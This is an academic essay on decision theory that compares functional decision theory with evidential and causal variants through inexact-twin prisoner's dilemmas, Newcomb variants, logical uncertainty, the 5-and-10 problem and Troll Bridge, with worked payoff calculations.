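FDT and output-EDT can disagree only if something influences both the agent's output and an outcome she cares about. Such an influence is easier to imagine in a game than in the case of the burnt $10, because both players may be trying to follow the same decision theory. The theory's recommendation then influences both choices, so each choice is evidence about the other even if neither depends on the other.

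Exact twins are not such a case, because one function determines both their acts. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT, claims more broadly that any two agents who know they both follow FDT will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each runs the same decision-making procedure. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Sylvester Kollin denies that this is true of agents who could really exist.

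### Two approximations of one theory

An agent who followed FDT exactly would have to calculate the expected utility of every option using everything she believes. No real agent can do this, so real agents approximate, perhaps by averaging over random samples or by using rules of thumb when planning gets too hard. Two agents with different amounts of computing power will approximate differently. They therefore run different algorithms, and the output of one is a separate mathematical fact from the output of the other.

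Let I be the output of the ideal theory, F the output of the agent's own approximation, and G the output of the other player's. Kollin thinks of an approximation as the ideal plus some noise, so he draws one arrow from I to F and another from I to G, but none between F and G. If the agent intervenes on F, she cuts the arrow from I to F and leaves G unchanged, so she defects for the same reason as a causal agent. If she conditions on F instead, her output is evidence about I, and therefore about G.

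Kollin admits that he has no strong argument for the arrows leaving I and does not firmly understand what causation between logical facts is. But his conclusion about FDT requires only that F and G correlate and that G is not downstream of F.

He does not work out an example, but we can use the payoffs from the exact twins' game. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose that each player's output matches the ideal's with probability 0.9, independently of whether the other's does, and that the agent thinks the ideal is equally likely to return "cooperate" or "defect". The players' outputs are the same if both match the ideal or both differ from it, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

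Under output-EDT, cooperating is therefore worth 0.82 × $1,000,000 = $820,000, and defecting is worth 0.18 × $1,001,000 + 0.82 × $1,000 = $181,000. Under FDT, the other player cooperates with probability 0.5 either way, so cooperating is worth $500,000 and defecting is worth $501,000.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Act-EDT | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| Output-EDT | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| FDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |
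| CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Both evidential theories recommend cooperating, while FDT and CDT do not. This disagreement comes entirely from the back-door path through I. Updating and slips do not contribute to it, because the agent has observed nothing and her act always equals the output of her own algorithm.

### Who ends up richer

Agents who condition also earn more on average. When both players approximate output-EDT, which returns "cooperate", each cooperates 90% of the time and averages $900,100. When both approximate FDT, which returns "defect", each defects 90% of the time and averages $100,900.

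A functional theorist can answer that each of the functional agents would have lost another $1,000 by cooperating, given what the other player did. But a causal theorist says the same about exact twins, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that defense, because they judge decision theories by how much utility their followers tend to achieve. They also study ideal agents because they expect imperfect versions to have similar relative strengths and weaknesses. Kollin's argument gives a reason to doubt this, since perfect functional agents cooperate with each other as reliably as perfect evidential agents do, but imperfect functional agents cooperate less reliably than imperfect evidential agents.

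Kollin does not think that earnings show which theory is better, since each theory has its own measure of success. He assumes that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with an opponent who is similar but not identical.

Evidential agents do not always cooperate either. If the agent knew for certain what the ideal returned, she would expect the other player to match it 90% of the time whatever she did, and she would defect under output-EDT too. With these payoffs, she cooperates until she is about 99.986% sure of the ideal's output. Kollin adds that agents may be too crude to take their correlation into account. They may also have started from different simple principles and only gradually come to resemble the ideal, in which case their outputs may correlate weakly. This would make cooperation less likely under output-EDT, but it would not give a functional agent any more influence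 over the other player.

### Attempts to restore the link

A functional theorist might reply that the two players could be running the same algorithm, and that the agent should give this some probability. Kollin answers that a theory can be approximated in so many ways, perhaps infinitely many, that the probability is too small to matter. Whether it is too small depends on the payoffs. In the game above, a functional agent cooperates if she gives an exact match more than a 0.1% chance, because a million dollars is at stake and defecting gains her only $1,000. In Schwarz's version, both prisoners serve one year if they stay silent and five if they confess, and if only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If the other prisoner is otherwise equally likely to confess or stay silent, a functional agent needs a 43% chance of an exact match before she stays silent. Under output-EDT,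 an 82% correlation is enough, since she then expects 2.6 years if she stays silent and 4.1 if she confesses.

Perhaps real agents can follow the ideal exactly on simple problems, including the standard prisoner's dilemma, and need to approximate only on hard ones. Kollin answers that the players would have to divide the easy problems from the hard ones in exactly the same way. He treats an algorithm as one enormous table of situations and responses, so two tables that differ in a single row are different logical facts. This answer seems too strong, because F in the FDT formula is the output on one particular input, and rows for other inputs do not matter. He is more convincing when he says that hardly any agent follows the ideal exactly on the messy problems that matter most.

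The published formula also causes a problem here, because the variable a functional agent sets is the output of FDT when run on *her* model of the world. An agent with a slightly different model has a different variable. The two functions in the smoking lesion problem also had separate variables, but this made little difference to the smoker because the other function controlled at most $1,000, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the other function can control $1 million.

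Most real games also give the players slightly different payoffs. Kollin thinks ideal functional agents can handle this by choosing a single policy for both roles, as if they did not yet know which player they would be. But that works only if both then run the same policy, so agents who only approximate the ideal face the original difficulty again.

Agents might also converge on a standard way of approximating without communicating, as two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station. Kollin accepts that shared conventions would make the players more alike. Greater similarity helps an evidential agent proportionally, but it helps a functional agent only if the convention fixes every detail of the algorithm. An agent with more computing power would also have to waste some of it to match a weaker partner.

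The most interesting proposal is that each agent should reason as if she were the ideal. She knows that the other player is trying to do what the ideal recommends, so she asks what the ideal should return. If she sets I instead of F, both players' choices follow, and she cooperates. Kollin suspects that she would only be pretending to influence the other player's choice. He also argues that the proposal is self-defeating. If the agent knows that the other player is imagining a game between two ideal agents and will therefore cooperate, she can gain $1,000 by defecting. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect. This argument is less secure than the rest, because if the ideal would recommend exploiting such an opponent, both players would try to do so, and an agent who sets I should take that into account. Kollin allows that an agent might avoid mutual defection by not taking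 her own level of sophistication as given, but both players would have to do this, and they might have to give up some of their computing power.

### Slips or different functions

The proposal to set I has some support in the FDT paper, where the output of a calculator that sometimes makes errors still depends on the sum it is working on. A functional theorist could therefore describe the two players as unreliable calculators working on the same sum. On this description, I is the output of their shared algorithm, and the 10% of cases where a player departs from it are slips.

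Setting I to "cooperate" makes each player cooperate with probability 0.9, which gives the agent an expected $900,100. Setting it to "defect" gives an expected $100,900. Nothing in the graph influences I, so conditioning on I gives the same two values, and FDT and output-EDT agree again. So whether they disagree in this game depends on whether a shortcut is an error in computing the ideal function or a correct computation of a slightly different one.

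The probabilities are the same under both descriptions, so we cannot use them to decide which is right. The shortcuts do not seem much like slips, because a rule of thumb is part of how the agent makes her decision, whereas a cosmic ray interferes after she has made it. Her deliberation concludes with F, and she may never find out what the ideal would have returned. But if every difference from the ideal creates a new function, it is hard to see why a calculator with a faulty circuit counts as adding badly rather than as correctly computing something other than a sum.

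Imperfect predictors are less of a problem, because a predictor who studies the agent is approximating *her* algorithm, including its shortcuts. The forecast therefore depends on F, and Kollin accepts that there is a good argument for one-boxing under FDT. But he thinks the agent might take both boxes if the predictor is only a good psychologist.

The same distinction applies to a remark in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where a functional agent cooperates because the other player is running "a close approximation of" her algorithm. Kollin complains that nobody has explained why a close approximation should be enough. It would be enough if the other player had copied the agent's algorithm with some errors. G would then be downstream of F, and with an 82% match she would cooperate under FDT, for an expected $820,000 against $181,000. If both players are instead approximating something else,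 she defects with the same 82% match. Two people who have read the same books on decision theory are more like this second pair.

### Degrees of dependence

Functional theorists can avoid Kollin's conclusion by allowing subjunctive dependence to come in degrees, so that an agent has some influence on a similar algorithm and more on a very similar one. They must then explain what determines the degree. Conditional probability is the obvious choice, but it would give FDT the same verdicts as output-EDT whenever two agents resemble each other. The verdicts can still differ if FDT uses some other measure, but nobody has yet supplied one. If dependence instead requires exactly the same algorithm, FDT remains distinct, but small differences between agents prevent the cooperation that was supposed to be one of its attractions.

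One reader replied to Kollin that he takes the rules for logical variables too seriously. The reader argues that an agent adds such variables to her model because they help her predict what will happen when she decides, so different agents may draw them differently. She could then use one variable for herself and a similar opponent. But if she does so because their choices usually match, she is using the correlation to decide where the arrows in her model go. If she needs a different reason, the reply doesn't give one.

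Kollin compares the stricter version of FDT with an odd defence of CDT, which says that an exact physical duplicate of an agent *is* that agent. Her choice then controls what her duplicate does, so the two cooperate under CDT. Nobody regards this as a serious advantage of CDT, because painting one duplicate's room a slightly different colour would end the cooperation. Kollin thinks functional agents are in much the same position, although he grants that algorithms can match exactly somewhat more easily, because physical details such as location do not count.

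### Predictors who know only a nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a predictor does not need to run or model anyone's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, the predictor could look only at nationality. It could also rely on the agent's past choices, or paint one of the boxes the agent's favourite colour. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, which would mean that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

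Several of FDT's defenders accept that it recommends taking both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality, and deny that this is a fault. If the predictor fills the opaque box for Scots and leaves it empty for English people, an English agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. She already knows she is English, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and act-EDT also recommends taking both.

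Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, suggests that even this predictor's forecast might depend slightly on the agent's algorithm. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of why a Scottish agent takes both boxes. If her algorithm returned "one box" instead, those 10% might also take only one box. This would change the predictor's statistics a little, though perhaps not enough to change the forecast.

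Demski's example gives a degree of dependence smaller than the correlation, because it counts only the Scots who choose as the agent does for the same reason, not those who merely happen to agree with her. So a version of FDT could allow for degrees of dependence without turning into output-EDT. But to get the figure of 10%, we already have to know which similarities count as sharing a reason, and a measure of dependence was supposed to determine that.

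### Sudden changes of verdict

MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line where there is only a gradual difference. Suppose a physical process makes people likely to take one box and also puts money in that box. An FDT agent treats this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. If that process changes step by step into a predictor who models the agent, then at some point a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation to one-boxing.

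A MIRI staff member replied that every theory has such switches. If two hotels cost nearly the same and one slowly raises its price, a guest will at some point abruptly prefer the other. Demski made a similar point about CDT, which can change its recommendation when the probability of one causal structure rises slightly.

These replies do not fully answer the objection. When the guest switches hotels, the two are almost equally good, so a mistake would matter very little. But if subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, the scores jump. If the process is right 99% of the time, two-boxing is better by $1,000 just before the process counts as running the agent's algorithm, and one-boxing is better by $979,000 just after. A functional theorist can smooth out the jump by letting the dependence grow gradually, but then she again needs a way to measure it. Output-EDT avoids this problem because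 its scores change only as fast as the probabilities do.

### What counts as the same algorithm

Even exact sameness may not be well defined. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, this calculator works out a sum and returns its negative. If people in that country use the sign for positive numbers, it does the same thing as an ordinary calculator. He argues that no fact beyond how the sign is interpreted settles which algorithm the calculator is running. A predictor's simulation of the agent would have the same problem, so whether she should take one box under FDT would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

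One commenter answered that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that we can match their states so that they always correspond. If an agent says "one box" and her simulation says "une boîte", she can compare the outcomes of these matching outputs without deciding whether the algorithms are strictly the same. This works well for differences in notation, but not for two approximations that sometimes return different answers, because no relabelling makes them correspond on every input.

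Relabelling can also make too many things correspond to the agent's algorithm. MacAskill worries that some part of the US economy might happen to match it under a suitable interpretation, so the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. Demski agrees that a good account of computation must rule this out, but he thinks we need such an account anyway, for example to say which physical systems are conscious, if consciousness depends on computation. He also suggests treating logical dependence as subjective, as many people already treat probability.

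An evidential agent needs less from such an account. She has to identify her own algorithm, which was already difficult in the smoking lesion, but she does not have to decide whether the other player is running it too. She needs only the probability that the other player will cooperate given that her own algorithm returns "cooperate".

### Whose output is the agent supposing?

Schwarz reads FDT more broadly than Kollin does. He thinks the agent has to suppose that FDT recommends a certain option to everyone who follows it, in any period of history. For inexact twins, this means setting I, so the players cooperate. But Schwarz argues that this reading has strange results in other cases.

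In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he has children under FDT and is worse off than if he had followed CDT. One commenter objected that the story requires an endless line of miserable ancestors. Schwarz replied that the story is possible because he did not mean the father's choice to match the son's with certainty.

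He also asks whether FDT's other recommendations can change when an agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem. If they can, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. If they must stay the same, an agent whose payoffs differ slightly from her opponent's cannot suppose that both of their answers change together. To handle inexact twins, FDT would then need a rule for deciding which problems are similar enough for their answers to change together.

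The example about the father is still a problem for output-EDT. Suppose the father and son both approximate the same theory, with the same 82% match as before, and the son exists only if his father chose to have children. Without updating on his own existence, the son has an 82% chance of existing if his algorithm returns "have children" and an 18% chance if it does not. He therefore has children if he values a miserable life with them at more than about 22% of a happy life without them. Under FDT on Kollin's stricter reading, his father's choice does not depend on his, so he stays childless and happy.

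## Conditioning on what an algorithm outputs: is it still evidential reasoning?

Every output-EDT score so far has relied on the agent giving each possible output of her algorithm a positive probability. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires certainty about mathematical facts, and what an algorithm returns on a given input is a mathematical fact.

The requirement follows from a rule of probability: if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues apply the rule to the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, and any statement implies a mathematical truth, including "1 + 1 = 2". So anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit, even if she has never tried to calculate it. The same applies to programs, because Peano arithmetic,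 a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove the output of any program that eventually stops. As Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* (2016), probabilities that respect all these proofs must give the true output a probability of 1.

An agent who knew all of mathematics would assign probability 0 to every output of her algorithm except the actual one. Conditioning on any of those other outputs would mean dividing zero by zero. EDT ignores options with probability 0, so she would have nothing to compare with the option she was going to take.

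### Supposing something possible instead

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent who asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. She might in this way avoid supposing something impossible, since she could have used a different function. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied the function she really uses, so if she imagines replacing only her own function, the forecast stays the same. To make the forecast change too, she has to imagine the predictor reasoning as if her real function returned a different output, which is the impossible supposition she was trying to avoid.

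In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek reads "my algorithm" as a description, so what the algorithm returns is a contingent fact. He argues that an agent has to suppose something impossible only if she is certain which function she runs and would remain certain while imagining that it returned something else. Few people are in this position, though he suggests someone might reach it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might also be in this position, and FDT's inventors originally had such agents in mind.

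Kocurek's proposal works better for a functional theorist than for an evidential one. His agent takes one box and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, whereas an agent who conditions on the output of an algorithm picked out by description does not smoke. To agree with FDT, the agent who conditions has to condition on what a particular program returns, which requires her to be uncertain about mathematics.

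### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

Someone who knows exactly what program a computer is running may still not know what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss whose result she can learn only by looking, or she may not have had time to work out what the program does. The second kind of uncertainty, which she can resolve by thinking, is logical uncertainty, and output-EDT depends on it.

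Garrabrant and colleagues developed a theory of logical uncertainty based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Traders look for mistakes in the prices. For example, if a share in a statement and a share in its negation together cost 90 cents, a trader can buy both and make 10 cents without knowing what the statement means. An algorithm that sets prices is a "logical inductor" if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

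Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists and that its probabilities have many desirable properties. If it cannot predict the distant digits of π, it learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7. It learns to recognise patterns among provable statements, often long before it could prove the statements one by one. It also learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

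With probabilities like these, an agent can use the output-EDT formula while she is still deliberating. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her algorithm returns "one box", and a 29.7% chance that it returns "one box" and the opaque box is full. The chance of a full box given that it returns "one box" is then 29.7 / 30 = 99%. She can calculate this even if her algorithm will in fact return "both".

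But logical induction does not guarantee that such conditional probabilities are sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, a mathematician could explain what would follow if the theorem were false, such as that certain unusual elliptic curves exist. Once the theorem was proved, a mathematician could derive anything from its falsity, including 1 = 2. The first answer seems better, and a logical inductor may well give it while the question is open. In the long run, however, the inductor's probability that the theorem is false goes to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee about probabilities conditional on the theorem being false.

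The market analogy suggests why. A bet on what happens if the algorithm returns "one box" is called off if it returns "both". If it always returns "both", nobody can profit by correcting a wrong price for that bet. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a post on decision theories built from logical inductors, raises the same problem about acts, warning that conditional estimates may be nonsensical for an act the agent almost certainly will not take.

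Logical induction shows that an agent can have coherent probabilities for her own output before she has worked it out. But its guarantees mostly concern what happens eventually, and the algorithm is far too slow to use, so it does not show that she can rely on the resulting scores in any particular decision.

### Five dollars or ten

These scores can go wrong even in an easy choice. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Jessica Taylor describes an agent who lives in a deterministic world, knows her own source code, and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose she is certain she will take the $5. As in the choice between $1 and $100, the expected utility of the better option is then undefined. If her program replaces the missing value with a low number, she takes the $5, and her belief turns out to be true.

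An agent who relies on proofs can prove that the better option would be worse. Suppose she looks for proofs about what follows from each choice and acts on the first full comparison she finds. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

If she finds a proof of S, she takes the $5. The first half of S is then true because she gets $5. The second half is also true, because she does not take the $10, and in standard logic "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. So if S is provable, S is true.

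This is enough to prove S. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. So as long as Peano arithmetic can verify how the agent's program works, it proves S, and if the agent finds that proof first, she takes the $5. S is true, but only because she doesn't take the $10, so it doesn't show what she would get by taking it.

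Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, found a similar fault in a theory that searches for proofs about the best outcome first, then the next best, and so on. They apply it to a program that can choose "High", "Med" or "Low", worth 3, 2 and 1, but always chooses "Low". Since the program never chooses "Med", one can prove in arithmetic that if it did, the outcome would be worth 3. So if the theory considers "Med" before "High", it names "Med" as the program's best option.

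The fault disappears when an agent using the theory evaluates its own program. If the agent could prove that it would not take some act, it could also prove that the act led to the best outcome, which would be a reason to take it. Soares and Fallenstein still find the theory's failure with other programs troubling. They doubt that what an output logically implies is the right guide to what would happen if the program returned it.

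A more direct remedy is the chicken rule. If an agent ever proves that she will not do something, she immediately does it. She can then never find such a proof unless arithmetic proves a contradiction. An agent who uses probabilities can similarly take any act to which she gives a probability of zero. Either way, she rules out none of her options, so she can condition on each of them.

### Exploring less and less

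She could also act at random occasionally, so that every option has some chance of being taken. Suppose she takes the $10 with a small probability ε. Its expected utility, given that she takes it, is then 10ε / ε = $10, however small ε is. Taylor noticed that this makes the belief "I always take the $5" extremely unstable, because any nonzero chance of taking the $10 is enough to correct it.

Demski (2021) points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent who keeps trying everything through random exploration will eventually press a button that destroys the world. Taylor avoids this by using exploration only to define the agent's expectations. Her agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that compares conditional probabilities with given numbers. When a condition has a probability of zero, an ordinary oracle could give any answer. Taylor instead requires the oracle's behaviour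 to be a limit of cases in which every possible set of answers has some chance of occurring. She proves that a suitable oracle exists for any finite set of programs that meets her conditions, and that an agent who uses it always takes the $10, without ever having to take the $5 to find out what it is worth.

The method resembles trembling-hand perfection in game theory, which requires a strategy to make sense even if players might choose the wrong action by accident. Philosophers have also proposed treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, an approach that goes back to Karl Popper. An agent can then have probabilities conditional on events whose probability is zero, but she still needs some way to choose their values.

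Taking a limit gives an obvious answer about the two bills, but in Newcomb's problem the answer depends on what we let vary. Suppose an agent has settled on taking both boxes, but on rare occasions a coin toss that the predictor cannot foresee makes her take only the opaque one. The opaque box is full 1% of the time whatever the coin does, so taking one box averages $10,000 and taking both averages $11,000. If she had settled on one box instead, the opaque box would be full 99% of the time, and the averages would be $990,000 for one box and $991,000 for both. Either way, she learns to take both boxes, however rare the coin tosses are.

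Now suppose that the random variation affects the output of her algorithm and that the predictor forecasts this output with the usual accuracy. One-boxing then averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Taylor's approach can preserve this connection between output and forecast, because the randomness is in an oracle that all the programs consult, including any program the predictor runs. But an agent who explores has to know whether the forecast varies with her choice. FDT's graph is meant to supply this information. An evidential theorist can reply that the agent already has it, as a probability for each combination of output and forecast.

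Paul Christiano, who has defended EDT, describes the need to condition on the impossible as an important argument for CDT that he had previously left out (*EDT vs CDT 2*, 2018). Taylor's comparison of the two theories makes the argument look weaker. A causal agent in a deterministic world can always score each option, but only by imagining that something overrides the laws of physics and changes her act. If she always takes the $10, imagining herself taking the $5 means imagining a broken law, which could have other consequences as well. So CDT's answers may depend on strange assumptions too.

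### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule solves the problem of the two bills but creates another. Sam Eisenstat found an example of the new problem, which first appeared as a few lines of code in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In that version, a program gets 5 if it plays safe. If it takes a risk, it gets 10 when Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. A story about a troll was later added to the example.

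An agent wants to get across a river. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10 to her, and wading through the stream 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10, if and only if she crosses it for a bad reason. The agent assigns probability 1 to anything that arithmetic proves, and 0 only to what it disproves. She follows the chicken rule, which means she crosses if her probability of crossing is 0. Otherwise, she chooses the option with the higher conditional expected utility, and wades if there is a tie. The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as a bad reason.

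If arithmetic is consistent, the chicken rule never makes her cross. It could do so only if arithmetic proved that she would not cross, and since she would then cross, arithmetic could prove that too. So it looks as if she could just walk across and get her 10. But let B be the statement "if she crosses, the bridge blows up", and consider the following argument:

1. Suppose arithmetic proves B, and suppose that she crosses.
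2. She is certain of B because it is provable. If crossing had a positive probability, its expected utility would be −10, and she would have waded.
3. So crossing must have had a probability of zero, and she crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll counts this as a bad reason and blows up the bridge.
5. Therefore, if B is provable, B is true.
6. Arithmetic can verify all of this, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

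She is therefore certain that the bridge will blow up if she crosses, so she wades. Her decision does not depend on how much she trusts arithmetic or how bad the explosion would be. She would still wade if the explosion were worth −0.000001, because wading is worth 0 and she sees no chance of getting the 10 for crossing safely.

Those who think that some mathematical facts depend on others in one direction only would calculate differently. On their view, crossing does not affect whether arithmetic is consistent. Let p be the agent's probability that arithmetic is inconsistent. If crossing leaves p unchanged, the expected utility of crossing is 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p, so she should cross if p is below one half. The table gives the scores for p = 1%.

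| | Cross | Wade |
|---|---|---|
| Output-EDT | −10 | 0 |
| FDT, if crossing does not affect consistency | 9.8 | 0 |

The agent cannot escape the argument by being less certain about mathematics in general, because it requires only that she accept the proofs she finds and eventually find this one. An agent who uses logical induction may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, and then discover the proof and never cross again. Random exploration does not help either if the troll also treats it as a bad reason to cross. Like the chicken rule, exploration makes her take actions for reasons other than their merits. Taylor left open whether a version of Troll Bridge would also defeat her method of taking limits.

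### Is it a mistake to wade?

There is an argument for wading. An onlooker who knows the agent's source code and sees her step onto the bridge should conclude that her logic has failed and expect an explosion. The conditional expectation of −10 is therefore correct as a prediction about someone seen crossing. An evidential theorist who thinks an agent should judge an act by what it would indicate has no obvious reason to use a different number.

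Wading is easiest to defend for an agent who acts only on proofs. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so she cannot prove that the bridge is safe, and refusing to cross is a kind of caution. This defence does not apply to an agent who uses probabilities, who should be able to judge that the bridge is probably safe and take the risk. Instead, she becomes certain of disaster through an argument that looks circular, since she rejects crossing because only a fool would cross, yet crossing is foolish only because she has rejected it.

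A chess player who reasoned this way would play badly. Suppose she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She decides against it because usually only poor players endanger their queens, and a poor player would bungle the next few moves. She should judge the move by where it leads if she keeps playing as well as she can, rather than treat it as a sign that she has become a worse player.

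Supporters of logical counterfactuals think the agent at the bridge mistakes a symptom for a cause. An inconsistency in arithmetic might make her cross, but crossing cannot make arithmetic inconsistent. The case therefore has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with the inconsistency in place of the lesion. But a fact about arithmetic, unlike a lesion, might influence what a mathematical function returns, so naming a specific program no longer makes output-EDT agree with FDT.

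This makes Troll Bridge a stronger case against the collapse than the problem of whether to burn $10, where nobody could explain what mathematical fact might link the agent's choice to her death. In Troll Bridge, the troll's rule and the agent's program specify the link. The disagreement still depends on the claim that consistency influences the agent's output and not the other way round, which an evidential theorist need not accept.

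Demski thinks there is a good case on both sides. He argues that if an agent's expectations about what would happen if she took an action differ from her expectations conditional on taking it, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that she will accept and that guarantee her a loss overall. He concludes that the two expectations should be equal, as an evidential theorist would say. But he also thinks that agents who wade are doing something silly.

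His proposed solution is to let the two expectations differ inside the argument while keeping them equal in reality. Suppose an agent acts on what she expects to happen if she crosses, and that this expectation and her conditional expectation are both +10. If arithmetic proves B, as step 1 assumes, her conditional expectation falls to −10, but the expectation she acts on can stay at +10. She then crosses because she expects it to go well, which is not a bad reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. Step 2 therefore fails, and Löb's theorem can't be applied. B is never proved, and both expectations remain at +10.

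Demski has not yet found a general theory that produces this result. One reader objected that the agent can't just be stubbornly convinced that crossing is worth +10, because her expectation should depend on how likely she thinks arithmetic is to be consistent. The proposal still shows how the verdicts could match without the theories being the same. Conditioning would never give such an agent a different answer in a real choice, but she would get the right conditional expectations only because she did not base her decisions on them.

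### Does "evidential" still fit?

Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory gives some support to calling this kind of conditioning evidential. In his system, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and to act is to make a proposition true. His formula does not require the proposition to be about bodily movement. An agent who finishes deliberating and concludes "cooperate" seems to make it true that her algorithm returns "cooperate" on this input. One could object that the output was a mathematical truth all along, but if the world is deterministic, her bodily act was also settled before she deliberated, and evidential theorists do not usually think this prevents her from choosing it.

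Output-EDT also fits well with Demski's account of the idea behind EDT. On what he calls the inferential theory, an agent should reason about the consequences of an act just as she would reason about information she has added to what she knows. A Bayesian does this by conditioning on the act, and a logician by adding it as an axiom and seeing what follows. Output-EDT also makes the mistake at the bridge that critics expect of an evidential theory, which is to treat an option as a symptom. Dai described his own theory as evidential, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who disagree with him about the merits of the approach, used the same term in their footnote.

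The need for an unusual theory of probability is a weak reason not to call this reasoning evidential. Act-EDT needs one too if the agent can work out what she will do. FDT has a similar problem. Schwarz worries that an agent who supposes something impossible may end up with beliefs that violate the axioms of probability. If she supposes a contradiction, for instance, she may have to give both a statement and its negation a probability of 1, although the two should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" may mean something different in the agent's reasoning from what it means in the axioms, so her beliefs can satisfy the axioms as we understand them even if she reasons by a different logic. Whether or not this reply works, evidential and functional theorists both have to explain how an agent can reason about outputs that her algorithm does not return.

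It is harder to explain why an evidential agent should not update. Conditioning is an attractive way to evaluate an act partly because it matches learning. The expected utility of an act is what the agent would expect if she learned that she was going to perform it. But someone holding the letter about termites has also learned that the letter came. Under output-EDT, she sets that knowledge aside and asks what she would have expected if she had learned only that her algorithm returns "pay". Her evaluation therefore no longer matches what she would expect after learning one more fact.

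A defender can say that she is still reasoning evidentially, but as an act-EDT agent would if choosing her response before any letter arrived. However, an agent can want to adopt a policy in advance without having a reason to follow it once the letter has come. This objection does not arise in Newcomb's problem or at the bridge, because the agent there has nothing to update on.

Output-EDT ranks outputs, whereas standard evidential theory ranks acts. The two can differ, since an output may fail to produce the corresponding act if a cosmic ray intervenes. One might object that this change abandons evidential theory, but it seems to develop the theory instead, because Jeffrey's own idea of ratification already separates the decision from the act.

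"Evidential" accurately describes how output-EDT compares options, but not how it treats what the agent has observed. Someone who argues that FDT is just EDT can fairly use the word in the first sense, but she cannot then assume that Jeffrey's reasons for conditioning also support ignoring a letter.

The name also doesn't show that FDT and output-EDT are the same theory. In his comments on MacAskill's draft, Demski said that logical induction had so far provided only a "logically uncertain evidential conditional". He thought this conditional was closer in spirit to EDT, and that it behaved more like FDT in some problems but not in general. On this view, logical induction makes it possible to define output-EDT but does not supply the logical counterfactuals that FDT requires.

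## Whether logical causation adds anything to conditional probability

FDT requires a graph of what depends on what, while output-EDT requires only probabilities. The two theories can therefore give different verdicts only if the graph contains something that conditioning on F leaves out.

### One set of probabilities, two graphs

Suppose an agent's algorithm can return "yes" or "no", and so can some other program, whose output we can call G. She wins $100 if G is "yes", and returning "yes" costs her $10. She starts with these probabilities:

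| | G is "yes" | G is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| F is "yes" | 45% | 5% |
| F is "no" | 5% | 45% |

If F is "yes", the chance that G is "yes" is 45 / 50 = 90%, so under output-EDT returning "yes" is worth 0.9 × $100 − $10 = $80. If F is "no", the chance that G is "yes" is 10%, so returning "no" is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10, and she therefore returns "yes".

Under FDT, the answer depends on the direction of the arrow between F and G. If the other program consults hers, the arrow runs from F to G. Setting F then changes G, and the scores are again $80 and $10. If her program consults the other one, the arrow runs from G to F. Setting F cuts this arrow, so G has a 50% chance of being "yes" whatever she returns. Returning "yes" is then worth $40 and "no" is worth $50, so she returns "no". The scores would be the same if a hidden common cause linked F and G.

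She cannot tell from her probabilities which graph is right. Graphs constrain probabilities through the causal Markov condition, which *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) describes as the central pillar of the theory connecting the two. This condition requires the probabilities to satisfy every conditional independence that the graph implies. A graph with only two variables and an arrow between them implies none, so any probabilities for F and G fit both graphs.

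Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering such structure among logical facts "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and are not sure that Pearl's framework can solve it. Pearl explained how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody can experiment on a function by forcing it to return a different output.

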